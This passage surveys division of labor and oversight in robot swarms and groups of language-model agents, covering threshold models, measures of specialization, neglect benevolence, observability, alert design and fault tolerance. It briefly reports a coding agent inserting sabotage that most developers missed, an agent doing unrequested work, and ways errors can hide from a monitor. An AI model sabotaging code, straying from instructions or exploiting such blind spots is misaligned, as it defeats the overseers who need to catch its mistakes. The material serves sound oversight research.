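Self-reinforcing thresholds make it hard to restore a group after removing some of its members. In another simulation with 100 workers, Theraulaz and colleagues removed the 50 specialists in task 1 and later put them back. The remaining workers began to take over the task only if the absence lasted more than about 1,700 time units. If it lasted more than about 3,700, they tended to keep doing the task even when the specialists returned. With fixed thresholds, the returning specialists would have lowered the stimulus, and the replacements would have stopped.

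This is a prediction from a simulation. The biologist Sean O'Donnell had removed the workers that fetched water from real colonies of the wasp *Polistes instabilis* and seen others replace them after a delay. Either kind of threshold could explain that delay. The experiment would have shown that thresholds change with experience only if the replacements had kept fetching water after the original workers returned.

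*Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations* (2026) describes a similar process among competing simulated learners. Each learner started with a weight of 0.25 for each of four market conditions: rising, falling, flat and volatile. A learner that happened to win a few early rounds in one condition became better at it and won more. After 500 rounds, each of the four learners in the paper's example had its largest weight, between 0.75 and 0.82, on a different condition.

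A language-model agent's notes may act like a falling threshold. If an agent has written notes on the payment module, the next payment task is easier for it, so it may take that task and write more notes. If an overseer replaces the agent but keeps the notes, the new agent could end up specializing in payments too.

### Foraging robots with different thresholds

Krieger, Billeter and Keller (2000), in *Ant-like task allocation and recruitment in cooperative robots*, tested thresholds on groups of physical robots. Science News' *Calculating Swarms* describes the setup. Up to 12 Khepera robots, each 55 millimeters across, searched an area of 9 square meters for tokens representing food and carried them to a nest. The nest had a numerical energy level, which rose when robots brought in food and fell as they used energy. Moving took more energy than waiting, and carrying a token took the most.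 A robot left to forage when the nest's energy fell below that robot's threshold.

The experimenters gave the robots different thresholds because robots with the same threshold and the same information all switch activity at the same moment, as Krieger and Billeter explain in a companion paper, *The call of duty*. Suppose three robots have thresholds of 90, 80 and 70. If the energy falls to 75, two of them leave and one stays in reserve. If all three had a threshold of 80, they would leave and stop together, whether the nest needed one forager or three. Coding agents with identical instructions could similarly all rush to repair the same broken build.

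Groups generally foraged more efficiently than a single robot and kept the nest's energy higher. The benefit began to shrink above about three robots, probably because the robots got in one another's way, as the puck-gathering robots did. Energy stayed stable with teams of three, six and nine but declined steadily with 12, although it never fell below zero. In some trials, a robot that had found a rich area could recruit another, which made groups more efficient when food was clustered.

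The experiments show that a simple rule can set the number of robots at work without a dispatcher. They reveal less about how individual roles emerge, because the experimenters chose the thresholds that determined which robots would go out first. In *Division of Labour in a Group of Robots*, Labella, Dorigo and Deneubourg had each robot adjust one of its own settings using only local information. This was enough to produce a division of labor, and the robots best at retrieving objects were more likely to become active retrievers.

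### Measuring specialization

An overseer who suspects roles have formed needs a way to measure them. *Learning and Measuring Specialization in Collaborative Swarm Systems* (Li, Martinoli and Abu-Mostafa, 2004) distinguishes specialization from diversity, which is how much the members of a group differ. For example, two robots may differ in speed and still do the same jobs.

One measure of specialization is the mutual information between agents and tasks. It is the amount by which knowing who acted reduces uncertainty about which task they did:

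$$I = \sum_{a,k} p(a,k)\,\log_2\frac{p(a,k)}{p(a)\,p(k)}$$

Here $p(a,k)$ is the share of all jobs that were done by agent $a$ on task $k$, $p(a)$ is the agent's share of all jobs, and $p(k)$ is the task's share. Suppose two agents have completed 100 jobs:

| | Writing tests | Fixing bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 45 | 5 |
| Agent B | 5 | 45 |

Each agent did half the jobs and each task made up half the jobs, so $p(a)\,p(k)$ is 0.25 in every cell. The two large cells each contribute $0.45 \times \log_2(0.45/0.25)$, or 0.38, and the two small cells each contribute −0.12, for a total of 0.53 bits. The total would be 1 bit if each agent had done only one task, and 0 if both had split their jobs equally between the two tasks.

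Small samples can show specialization by chance. If two agents with no preferences have each done one job, half the time the jobs will be different and the measure will give a perfect score of 1 bit. The usual check is to shuffle the agents' names across the jobs many times and see how often the shuffled records score as high as the real one. If the agents' counts had been 30 and 20 instead of 45 and 5, the score would have been 0.03 bits, and about 7 percent of shuffles would have scored as high.

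A high score doesn't show why the agents took different roles. Agent A might have written tests because its prompt told it to, because it lacked permission to fix bugs, or because only tests were open when it started. An overseer can rule out the last two by restricting the calculation to moments when both agents could choose either task.

### Synergy among language-model agents

Some work has no separate tasks to count, because the agents all contribute to one result. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, studied this with a number game. Each agent proposes a whole number, and the sum has to match a hidden target. The agents cannot see one another's guesses and do not know how many agents there are. After each round they learn only whether the sum was too high or too low.

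Agents that all reason alike can get stuck. Suppose ten agents each guess a whole number, and their guesses have to add up to 305. If they all guess 30, the sum is 300, and if they all raise their guess to 31, it is 310. As long as they all make the same guess, the sum will be a multiple of ten. To reach 305, some have to change their guesses while others keep theirs.

Riedl looked for synergy, which is information that two agents give together but neither gives alone. As a simple illustration, suppose two agents each toss a coin, and an alarm sounds only if the results differ. One coin reveals nothing about the alarm, but the two together determine it, so the pair has 1 bit of synergy. For real guesses, Riedl divides the information that two agents' present guesses give about their next guesses into four parts:

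$$I(X_i, X_j;\,T) = U_i + U_j + R + S$$

$U_i$ and $U_j$ are the parts that only one agent provides, $R$ is the redundant part that either provides, and $S$ is the synergy. To check whether a score could be due to chance, Riedl compared it with scores from shuffled data. One shuffle mixed up the agents' identities, and another shifted their sequences of guesses in time so that the sequences no longer lined up.

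The main experiment used 600 groups of ten agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, an older model. A third of the groups received only the rules. In another third, each agent also received a persona with a name, an occupation and personality traits. The rest had personas and an instruction to think about what other agents might do. All three kinds of group showed synergy on average. But on one of the two main measures, only about 3.5 percent of individual groups were statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, which is no more than chance would produce. The evidence comes from pooling hundreds of groups, so an overseer would struggle to use this measure on a single group.

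The groups differed more in whether their agents had stable habits, such as always guessing higher than the others. Personas made such habits more common, and the instruction to think about others increased them further. Riedl attributes the differences in groups without personas to random variation and temporary drift. So synergy appeared without stable roles, and the stable roles came largely from the prompts. Success rates did not differ significantly among the three conditions. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with both did better, perhaps because their agents made different contributions toward a shared goal.

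*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) presents Riedl's method as a way to test claims that a group is more than the sum of its parts. Writers often base such claims on better performance alone. The method tests something that performance cannot show, but Riedl applied it to a single game that seems almost designed to reward synergy.

### Roles in shared worlds

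Other experiments give identical language-model agents a lasting environment and let them find their own work. Pal, Wang and Buehler (2026) placed hundreds of such agents in a simulated world where they could build devices and write programs to control them. Envisioning's *SwarmWorld* (2026), a summary of the work, reports that the agents became explorers, builders, caretakers and coordinators. Their role changes correlated with how mature the group's technology was. Most reuse of technology began when an agent observed an existing device rather than heard about one from another agent.

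The threshold model offers a plausible explanation. A group doesn't need a caretaker until it has devices to maintain, so the stimulus for that role grows as devices accumulate. But technology also matures with time, so the correlation could partly reflect how long the agents had been running. The groups built a wider and more resilient range of devices than the best of many isolated searches, although isolated searches were competitive at producing the single strongest device.

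*TerraLingua* (2026) tested more directly whether roles depend on shared objects. Its agents lived in a simulated world where they needed food and could leave lasting artifacts, including exploration plans and task records. Specialization was high in every condition except the one where agents could not perceive existing artifacts. In that condition, they also showed less joint action, tool use and altruism. Shared artifacts therefore seem to support specialization, but they may do so by making every kind of cooperation easier. An overseer who hides or deletes planning files to break up an unwanted role should expect useful cooperation to suffer too.

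Roles can become very stable even when agents are equally skilled. *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (2026) measured how firmly the division of labor became established. The score leveled off at 0.972 for agents with symmetric skills and 0.985 for agents with complementary ones. Complementary skills mainly made the roles form faster.

Emergent organization can also use more tokens than a designed one. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) describes groups of identical agents that had to combine scattered facts and built their own hubs and relays to pass them on. A self-organized group used as many tokens as about 21 independent agents, twice as many as a group with a designed hub. Its agents used tokens waiting for the hub and negotiating who would send what. If an overseer sees that a hub keeps forming, assigning one may save tokens and would also make it clear which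 agent to watch.

### Prompts, models and starting order

Apparent roles can disappear when the prompts change. *Beyond Division of Labor* (2026) reports experiments in which groups of agents, including a planner and an executor, solved mathematics problems. The experimenters then deleted the role descriptions but kept the agents, their order and their budget. They counted the division of labor as collapsed when every agent gave its own final answer in the first cycle. For each of three models, this happened in at most 12 percent of cases with the role descriptions and at least 84.6 percent without them. The planner changed most, from seldom answering to nearly always answering.

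This is strong evidence that the roles came from the prompts, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The prompt without roles also asked every agent for its current best answer, which would have encouraged them to do the same thing. The roles did not improve the first answer.

The threshold model suggests why these agents did not divide the work themselves, while agents in shared worlds did. When an ant feeds the brood, the brood needs less food, so the other ants respond less. But an agent that answers a mathematics problem does not change the other agents' prompts, which still contain the same request. Roles may therefore be more likely to emerge on a task board that marks jobs as done than in a discussion where every agent has the same question to answer.

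Differences between the underlying models can also look like emergent roles. *OpenLife* (2026) followed six agents through about 10,500 chat messages and 70,000 turns of work. Their writing became easier to tell apart over time, and they took on different social roles. But the six ran on four different models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, so they were not all alike to begin with. Distinct writing is a sign of diversity, but it does not show that the agents did different work.

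Starting order is harder to rule out because it affects what each agent finds in the workspace. An agent that starts first sees an empty board and may write a plan, while later agents see the plan and carry it out. *Drop The Hierarchy And Roles* (2026) reports an experiment with 25,000 tasks, eight models and groups of 4 to 256 agents. Given only a fixed order of turns, agents invented specialized roles and declined tasks outside their competence. Nobody assigned the roles, but the order may have influenced which agent took which role.

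Experimenters can separate these causes by randomizing. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* shuffled the tasks before each run so that an agent's number revealed nothing about its task. An overseer with a test copy of the workspace could run the same group ten times with the same starting order. If roles arise from early luck, each of four identical agents should become the coordinator in about a quarter of the runs. If the agent that starts first becomes the coordinator in seven of the ten, luck is an unlikely explanation, because the chance of it favoring that agent so often is less than 1 percent.

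To find the source of a role, the overseer could then change one thing at a time. The role comes from the prompt if it moves when two agents exchange prompts, and from the agents' experience if it moves when they exchange notes. If another agent takes over the role whenever its holder leaves, the source is probably a need in the workspace, and replacing agents will not end the role.

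## Seeing and steering a robot swarm from outside

An overseer who knows how roles arise in a group may still be unable to follow or redirect the group while it works. Robotics researchers study this problem under the name human-swarm interaction, usually with one operator at a computer and a swarm some distance away. *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms* (Kolling, Walker and colleagues, 2015) surveys the early research and gives three reasons for having an operator: a person can notice when the swarm's automatic behavior is failing, may have information the robots lack, and can tell them when the goal changes.

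### Effort and group size

Kolling and colleagues compare the operator's effort to the running time of an algorithm. If the robots work independently and each needs regular attention, the effort grows in proportion to their number. For example, if each robot needs 20 seconds of attention every five minutes, one operator can look after at most 15. If the robots coordinate by themselves and the operator only has to mark a region on a map for them to search, 1,000 robots take no more effort than ten. In the worst case, the robots depend on one another but cannot coordinate without help, as when an operator controls several robots pushing the same box. The effort then grows faster than the number of robots, because each new robot can interfere with all the others, and doubling the group from five to ten raises the number of pairs from 10 to 45.

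Swarms are attractive because the operator's effort should stay constant as robots are added. But in complex tasks, operators usually divide the swarm to do several things at once. Their effort then depends on the number of subgroups, and it rises further if the subgroups interfere with each other.

### Four ways to steer

The simplest method is to switch algorithms. The operator picks a behavior, such as spreading out, gathering or flocking, from a library and tells the robots to run it. The operator must know what each behavior looks like and predict how it will work in the current surroundings. In one experiment in the survey, operators chose whether a swarm scattered among obstacles should spread out or gather to cover as much ground as possible. Over 50 trials, their choices improved from about 60 percent correct, little better than chance, to about 80 percent. One broadcast can reach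 the whole swarm, though the robots may need time to settle into the new behavior.

Operators can also keep the algorithm and change its parameters. In a model of animal groups by the biologist Iain Couzin and colleagues, each animal moves away from very close neighbors, lines up with those at a middle distance and approaches those farther off. Changing these three distances can turn a loose swarm into a rotating ring or a group that moves in parallel. The operator has to know how a setting for individuals will affect the collective pattern, which also depends on where the animals start. Designers usually set the parameters before the swarm starts. Kolling and colleagues found hardly any tests of this method with human operators, so there is little evidence of how quickly a swarm responds to it.

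An operator can steer a swarm by stigmergy, altering the robots' environment with virtual pheromones or beacons. Parunak and colleagues used digital pheromones in this way for unmanned vehicles. The operator does not have to address any robot, but needs to know how robots react to each mark and where they are likely to go. Operators have steered up to 50,000 simulated robots with virtual pheromones. The swarm responds gradually because a robot reacts only when it senses a mark.

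*Human Swarm Interaction* (Kolling, Sycara and colleagues, 2013) compared beacons and direct commands as ways to produce the same behaviors in a foraging task. Untrained operators did better with direct commands. But simple autonomous swarms outperformed the operators in open environments, and the operators adapted better only where there were obstacles. Steering can therefore make a swarm worse at its task, so an operator should have some reason to think the swarm needs help before steering it.

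The remaining method is for the operator to control one or more robots directly and use them as leaders to guide the swarm. The operator has to know which robots are well placed to influence the rest. A leader responds at once, but its influence takes time to pass from neighbor to neighbor. Steering a leader by joystick also requires a connection with little delay. In some designs, the other robots recognize the leader and copy its direction, while in others they cannot recognize it and average its direction with those of their other neighbors. Operators generally had better control with recognizable leaders, but unrecognized leaders worked better when the robots' sensors were very inaccurate.

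These methods have rough counterparts for coding agents. An overseer could give all the agents a new procedure, change a setting such as how often they commit code, edit a shared specification, or redirect one agent whose work the others build on.

### Neglect benevolence

Models of robot supervision often assume that a robot's performance declines when nobody attends to it. Neglect tolerance is how long an operator can leave a robot alone before this happens. Swarms can show the opposite effect, neglect benevolence, in which the operator gets better results by waiting for the swarm to settle after a command.

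In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) had 21 people use 40 robots to search a simulated field, 100 meters on each side, for 40 targets. A target counted as found only if at least six robots detected it at once. When the operator broadcast a direction, each robot received it with a random error. Every two seconds, each robot then replaced its intended direction with the average of its own and its neighbors', so connected robots gradually converged on a common direction. A separate command made robots move apart if they were closer than 1.5 meters and together if they were more than 3 meters apart.

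Each person did one search with no delay, one with a 10-second delay in each direction, and one with the same delay and a display that predicted where the robots would be.

| Average result | No delay | Delay | Delay with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands issued | 27.8 | 17.8 | 18.9 |
| Connectivity of the swarm | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |
| Targets found | 19.9 | 16.7 | 18.9 |

The connectivity measure falls to zero when the swarm breaks into separate groups. Operators who had to wait to see the effect of a command issued fewer commands, and their swarms held together better. Each new direction brought back the random errors, which took several rounds of averaging to remove. The swarm's direction was also further from the one operators wanted in the searches where they used the spacing command most.

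The experiment shows that frequent commands can make a swarm less cohesive, but not that operators who wait find more targets. Operators with no delay issued the most commands and also found the most targets, although they had the advantage of seeing the robots' current positions. In their survey, Kolling and colleagues make the stronger claim that operators who issued frequent commands performed worse.

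In *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014) provided stronger support by proving mathematically that the effect exists in a class of linear systems. They also developed an algorithm to calculate the best time for a command. An invented example with one robot shows how waiting can help. Suppose a robot's speed in meters per second equals its distance in meters from its assigned position, so it slows down as it gets closer. It sets off from 0 toward a position at 10 meters, but the operator wants it to end up at 6 meters. If the operator changes the order immediately, the robot takes 4.1 seconds to get within 10 centimeters of 6 meters. If the operator waits 0.92 seconds, the robot is passing 6 meters when the order changes and can stop there. If the operator waits 2 seconds, the robot has gone too far and needs 5.3 seconds in total, including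 the wait. With many robots, no single moment is ideal for all of them, so the algorithm has to find the best compromise.

*Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015) reports that people can learn to judge roughly when to give a swarm a command, and that displays helped if they showed the quantities the robots were trying to agree on. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018) suggests estimating whether a swarm is ready from the time since the last command, how well the robots hold together and how accurately they follow the intended direction. For coding agents, an overseer might check how many agents have read the latest instruction and whether merge conflicts are becoming less frequent. None of this justifies delaying a stop command when agents are about to do something irreversible.

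### What a watched agent reveals

An operator can tell whether a swarm has settled only if the available data reveals its state. Control theory has an exact test for whether it does. Suppose a vector $x$ of $n$ numbers describes the state of a group. The state changes according to $x' = Ax$, where the matrix $A$ describes how the agents influence one another, and an observer receives the output $y = Cx$. The system is observable if an observer who knows $A$ and $C$ can work out the complete starting state from the output over some period of time.

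At the start, the output is $Cx$, its rate of change is $CAx$, and the rate at which that changes is $CA^2x$. Each of these gives the observer at least one equation for the unknown state. The test puts their coefficients into one matrix:

$$\mathcal{O} = \begin{bmatrix} C \\ CA \\ CA^2 \\ \vdots \\ CA^{n-1} \end{bmatrix}$$

The system is observable exactly when this matrix has rank $n$, meaning it contains $n$ independent equations for the $n$ unknowns. Higher powers of $A$ add no further independent equations. If the rank is less than $n$, at least two different states produce the same output forever.

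Take three agents in a line, each of which continually moves its own number toward those of its neighbors:

$$A = \begin{bmatrix} -1 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & -2 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & -1 \end{bmatrix}$$

An observer who watches only the middle agent has $C = (0, 1, 0)$. The three rows of the test matrix are then $(0, 1, 0)$, $(1, -2, 1)$ and $(-3, 6, -3)$. The last row is −3 times the second, so the rank is 2 and the observer cannot determine the whole state. The observer cannot detect equal and opposite changes to the values of the two end agents. If the agents start at 6, 5 and 4, the ends pull the middle agent equally hard in opposite directions, so it stays at 5. It also stays at 5 if they start at 4, 5 and 6, or if all three start at 5.

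If the observer watches the first agent instead, $C = (1, 0, 0)$ and the rows are $(1, 0, 0)$, $(-1, 1, 0)$ and $(2, -3, 1)$. These are independent, so the rank is 3. If the agents start at 6, 5 and 4, the observer sees a value of 6 that is changing at a rate of −1, and that rate is changing at a rate of 1. The second row gives $-6 + x_2 = -1$, so the middle agent is at 5. The third gives $12 - 15 + x_3 = 1$, so the far agent is at 4.

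Parlangeli and Notarstefano (2011), in *On the reachability and observability of path and cycle graphs*, worked out which single agents an observer can watch to learn the state of a whole line of agents. The agent at either end always works, whatever the line's length. Every position works only if the number of agents is a power of two. Watching more agents does not help if they are in the wrong positions. In a line of nine, an observer watching the second, fifth and eighth agents would miss a pattern in which the other six differ from the average by +1, −1, −1, +1, +1 and −1. Watching the first agent alone would reveal it.

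The problem in the three-agent line comes from symmetry, since swapping the two end agents makes no difference to the middle one. *Observability of Nonlinear Complex Networks in the Presence of Symmetries* (2013) gives a similar example for networks with more complicated rules, where an observer has to watch one of two symmetric agents to tell them apart. Language-model agents can have a similar problem. If one agent overestimates a cost by $10,000 and another underestimates a different cost by the same amount, the errors cancel, and a coordinator's report that gives only the total looks correct.

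The test also applies to steering. Because influence in these networks is equally strong in both directions, an operator can steer the group to any state through one agent if and only if watching that agent reveals the state of the whole group. A leader in the middle of the three-agent line pushes both ends equally, so it cannot create or remove a difference between them.

Passing the test does not guarantee an accurate estimate. In the three-agent line, an error of 0.1 in the first agent's measured rate of change would cause an error of 0.3 in the estimate for the far agent, and longer lines require derivatives of even higher order. The observer also has to know $A$, and nobody has such a matrix for a group of language-model agents. For these groups, the test is more useful as a reminder to ask which differences between agents the overseer could not see.

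### Summary displays and individual displays

Swarm operators often see a summary, such as the swarm's center. If half the robots drift 50 meters left and the other half drift 50 meters right, the center stays where it was. The summary should therefore also include a measure of the robots' spread.

Operators can do some tasks with only a good summary of the swarm. In one foraging experiment in the survey, each update gave operators either the position of one robot, the swarm's center and average orientation, or the position of every robot. Operators with the summary performed about as well as those who saw every robot, and the difference was not statistically significant. *From One to Many* (2024) cites earlier work in which a heat map of the whole swarm helped operators more than data from each robot. It also describes experiments in which larger and faster swarms made time seem to pass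 more quickly for operators, which could make it harder to judge how long to wait between commands.

The results are less clear when operators have to choose among targets. *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* (2020) compared a display of every individual with one that showed each group as a whole. Clutter in the individual display may have made it harder for people to find the object they were asked about. With the group display, information windows that stayed open helped people answer questions about the situation, but more of the highest-value targets were abandoned. A summary that works well for following a swarm's movement may therefore not be the best one for deciding what the swarm should do.

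### Deciding which alerts are worth an interruption

Even a good display requires someone to look at it. In the early 2000s, researchers at SRI International, a research institute in California, developed software that monitored incoming reports and interrupted a commander only when necessary. *Execution Monitoring in Agent Teams* (Berry, Wilkins and Lee, 2003) introduced the idea of the value of an alert, and *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams* (Wilkins, Lee and Berry, 2011) describes it in detail.

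They distinguish the value of information, which is how useful it is for making decisions, from the value of an alert, which also depends on how much it would disrupt the user. News of a delay may be useful but not worth an alert while the user is dealing with an attack. An alert about an old report adds no new information, but it may still be valuable if the user is about to make a decision that depends on the report and may have forgotten it.

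The software used adjustable rules instead of calculating this value as a number, because nobody could list every possible decision and its consequences. The rules sorted possible alerts into four levels of priority or suppressed them. By default, a unit had to be 30 seconds late or 150 meters out of position to trigger an alert. After an alert about a friendly unit, the software suppressed similar ones for two minutes. It reported a problem again only if the problem had become significantly worse, and it combined related alerts about several small units into one about the larger unit they belonged to. After 12 minutes, an alert was no longer a reason to suppress a new one, because the user might have forgotten it.

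Wilkins and colleagues tested the software on a simulated army operation with hundreds of people, robots and vehicles. In the most detailed 90 minutes, the software received more than 45,000 events, and the battalion commander's version issued 73 alerts, or about one every 74 seconds. The developers and their military advisers judged that it had missed no important situation and that fewer than 10 percent of the alerts were unnecessary. For comparison, the paper cites a study of a children's intensive care unit where 86 percent of alarms were false.

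These judgments came from people involved in the project, who had no firm data on how many unwanted alerts a commander would tolerate. The software also depended on a detailed plan of where each unit should be and when. It did not warn, for example, that casualties might cause a mission to fail, because nobody had modeled that. On a task board, similar rules could report a task when it had taken twice its expected time and again at four times, rather than every minute. But a problem that no rule describes would go unreported, and an overseer who relied on alerts might take the silence to mean that all was well.

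### People supervising coding agents

Two recent studies by Microsoft researchers describe how developers supervise coding agents. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers who regularly ran several agents at once. The most common number was three at a time, far fewer than swarm operators control, and all 14 said that coordinating and monitoring the agents took real effort. They most often missed errors and requests for clarification, so an agent could sit idle waiting for an answer.

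Eleven of the 14 divided the work so that agents would not touch one another's outputs. In Kolling and colleagues' terms, this keeps the effort roughly proportional to the number of agents. One developer had found that reconciling overlapping changes took longer than doing the tasks one after another would have. But separation also prevents the kind of coordination through a common repository that Edwards-Alexander observed in Barcelona.

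Long and colleagues then built ParallelPilot, a tool that identifies tasks likely to conflict, keeps summaries of each agent's work, and shows on one screen which agents are running, finished or waiting for help. Sixteen developers worked on two sets of six tasks, one with the tool and one without, and had 20 minutes for each set.

| Average result | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
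| Tasks completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Clear picture of overall progress (1–7) | 3.44 | 6.06 |
| Knew what each agent was working on (1–7) | 4.00 | 5.06 |
| Interventions redirected the agent (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |
| Felt in control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |

The tool greatly improved the developers' sense of overall progress, but the differences in the last two rows were not statistically significant. As with the summary displays for swarms, seeing the group better did not necessarily make it easier to steer. The last four rows are the developers' own ratings, so they do not measure how well anyone redirected an agent. The experiment was also short, and developers did not have to review code or merge changes, which could take up much of the time saved.

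Better alerts may not solve this either. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94 percent missed sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. Even with explicit warnings, 56 percent accepted the malicious code. SRI's software assumed that a user was aware of anything in a recent alert, which seems unsafe given this result. An overseer could instead require the person to confirm a high-priority warning before the change goes in, or have the workspace block the change until someone examines it.

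*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), the other study, is based on interviews with 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. The developers rarely watched agents in real time. They did most of their oversight before the work, when they set limits and agreed on a plan, or afterward, when they reviewed the results. During a run, they relied on rough signs such as an unusually long running time. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that this was partly because the developers gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. Longer tasks leave more time for mistakes to build up before anyone reviews the result.

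Neither study tested whether coding agents show neglect benevolence. One developer in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study described the opposite, an agent that after 30 minutes to an hour began doing things nobody had asked for. Newer models can probably work alone for longer, but an overseer may still have to give agents enough time to act on an instruction without leaving them alone so long that they stray from it.

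Swarm robots running an averaging algorithm will usually recover from a badly timed command if the operator leaves them alone and they are still connected. Some of the developers found that coding agents recovered less easily. One said that an agent did not get back on track even when given the right context, so the only solution was to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. Restarting an agent is simple if it works alone, but in a shared workspace the overseer also has to find out which files the agent changed and which other agents have already built on them.

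## What errors and faulty members do to a group

Winfield and Nembrini (2006), in *Safety in Numbers*, point out that researchers assert that robot swarms are robust more often than they test it, and that "robust" can mean several things. Engineers often assume that a group of simple agents is robust because another member can take over from any that fails. A swarm may also have no central part whose failure would stop it, cope with noisy sensors, or keep working when some robots break down completely. It may even keep working when some robots obstruct the rest, which is much harder. The’difference between breaking down and obstructing matters in a shared workspace too, because an agent that malfunctions without crashing keeps adding bad files.

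### Lost messages and distraction

Lesser and Erman ran an early test with the three-node version of Hearsay-II. Each node received one stretch of a spoken sentence, and the stretches overlapped so that at least one node had the whole of each word. The nodes exchanged likely phrases rather than sounds. *A Retrospective View of FA/C Distributed Problem Solving* (Lesser, 1991) reports that they reached the same result as a single program, slightly faster. When the experimenters then made the connection unreliable, Lesser and Corkill report that performance declined only gradually with up to half the messages lost, because the nodes could often compensate by doing more computation themselves.

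Incorrect messages caused what Lesser calls distraction. A node with good data might spend time extending a wrong phrase that a node with noisy data had hastily produced, instead of extending its own correct one. This significantly delayed the right answer, even at nodes with good data.

The robustness and the distraction had the same cause. Each node treated the phrases it received exactly like those it had produced itself, and it made no predictions about what the others would send. It could therefore keep working when a message was missing, but it also had no basis for treating a received message as suspect.

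In the later vehicle-tracking testbed, a node could lower its rating of an incoming hypothesis according to how credible it considered the sender. A separate setting determined how much incoming hypotheses influenced what the node worked on next. For example, a node might have a correct hypothesis rated 60 and receive a false one rated 80. If it halves all ratings from that sender, the false hypothesis drops to 40 and the node continues with its own. But the lower ratings would also delay the effect of a correct message from the same sender, and a wrong estimate of credibility can make things worse, as when Hudlická and Lesser's example system trusted a broken sensor more than a working one.

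A node that ignored the others would avoid distraction but lose their help. In one of Lesser's examples, two nodes track an aircraft through overlapping areas. Node A's sensor detects the aircraft at times 1 to 3, misses it at times 4 and 5, and picks up echoes of it at times 4 to 7. On its own, node A would join the real readings to the echoes and dismiss the whole track as an echo. Node B detects the aircraft from time 5 onward, which lets node A fill the gap and work out where the echoes came from. Node B is uncertain too, because it sees only part of the track. The two nodes have to adjust their interpretations together, so always accepting the more confident node's interpretation would not be enough.

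### Partly failed robots

Winfield and Nembrini studied a swarm that moves toward a beacon and surrounds it. The robots use radio to stay together. Each one regularly broadcasts its identity and those of its neighbors, and a robot that is losing contact with the group turns around. Winfield and Nembrini listed six possible robot faults and worked out how each would affect five collective behaviors if it occurred in a small share of the swarm, conservatively under 5 percent.

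A total loss of power is the worst fault for a robot but does the swarm the least harm, because the other robots drive around it as an obstacle. A robot whose radio fails wanders off and gets lost. If a robot's motors fail while its radio still works, it remains a neighbor to the others, so they tend to stay with it, and it can hold the whole swarm in place. A software fault that leaves a robot standing still could have the same effect. Of the 30 combinations of fault and behavior, 15 had no effect, nine had minor effects and six were serious. All six serious cases involved a robot that could no longer move but still took part in the swarm.

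In *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, Bjerknes and Winfield (2013) measured the anchoring effect with ten small robots that move together toward an infrared beacon. Each robot can sense whether the beacon's light reaches it, but not the direction of the light. Robots in the light keep slightly farther from their neighbors than robots shaded by others, and this difference moves the group toward the beacon. The method needs at least five robots. Bjerknes and Winfield made one or two robots fail and measured how long the rest took to leave the failed robots behind, with ten runs for each condition.

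| Failure | Average time to leave the failed robots behind |
|---|---|
| Baseline, if a failed robot did not slow the others | 328 seconds |
| One robot, complete failure | 387 seconds |
| Two robots, complete failure | 453 seconds |
| One robot, motors only | 879 seconds |
| Two robots, motors only | 1,279 seconds |

Times varied a lot between runs, so the small delay from one dead robot could be due to chance. But one robot with failed motors more than doubled the time. With two such robots, the swarm reached the beacon in only six of the ten runs, and up to three healthy robots stayed behind with the faulty ones.

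A task board can have the same weakness. If an agent crashes, its claim on a task can expire and another agent can take over. But an agent that keeps renewing its claim without making progress blocks the task and any work that depends on it.

### Why a larger swarm can be less reliable

Bjerknes and Winfield model their swarm as a k-out-of-N system, which works as long as at least $k$ of its $N$ members do. If $M$ is the average time before a robot fails, the probability that a robot is still working after time $t$ is $r = e^{-t/M}$, and the reliability of the swarm is

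$$R = \sum_{i=k}^{N} \binom{N}{i}\, r^i (1-r)^{N-i}$$

Each term is the probability that exactly $i$ robots are working. If a swarm of ten robots needs at least five working, and each robot runs for an average of eight hours before failing, the formula gives a reliability of 0.995 after 100 minutes and 0.71 after 300 minutes.

The formula assumes that the robots fail independently. A design fault shared by every robot, or a batch of bad batteries, would violate this assumption. The formula also treats a failed robot as merely absent, which would mean that adding robots always adds spares.

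Winfield and Nembrini had already shown with a simpler model how anchoring changes this. If a robot has a probability $p_1$ of failing in a way that stops the swarm and a probability $p_6$ of failing completely, then

$$R = (1-p_1)^N - p_6^N$$

The first term shrinks as the swarm grows, because each added robot could become an anchor. With $p_1 = 0.001$ and $p_6 = 0.1$, reliability peaks at 0.996 with three robots and falls to 0.90 with 100. Winfield and Nembrini warn against taking the best size literally, since three robots are too few to produce the swarm's behavior.

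The 2013 model adds the time a swarm needs to leave a faulty robot behind. A larger swarm moves more slowly and is wider, so this time grows in proportion to the number of robots, by about 88 seconds per robot. At the same time, failures become more frequent because there are more robots to fail. Bjerknes and Winfield assumed that the swarm could recover as long as no more than 10 percent of its robots had failed. Their figures give the following results:

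| Robots | Time to leave a faulty robot behind | Average time between failures | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 minutes | 48 minutes | 0.97 |
| 20 | 29 minutes | 24 minutes | 0.89 |
| 40 | 59 minutes | 12 minutes | 0.51 |

In a swarm of 40 robots, about five more fail while the swarm is still escaping from the first failed robot, and it can tolerate only four. If each robot lasted 24 hours on average instead of eight, a swarm of 70 would be as reliable as a swarm of 20 is with the shorter-lived robots.

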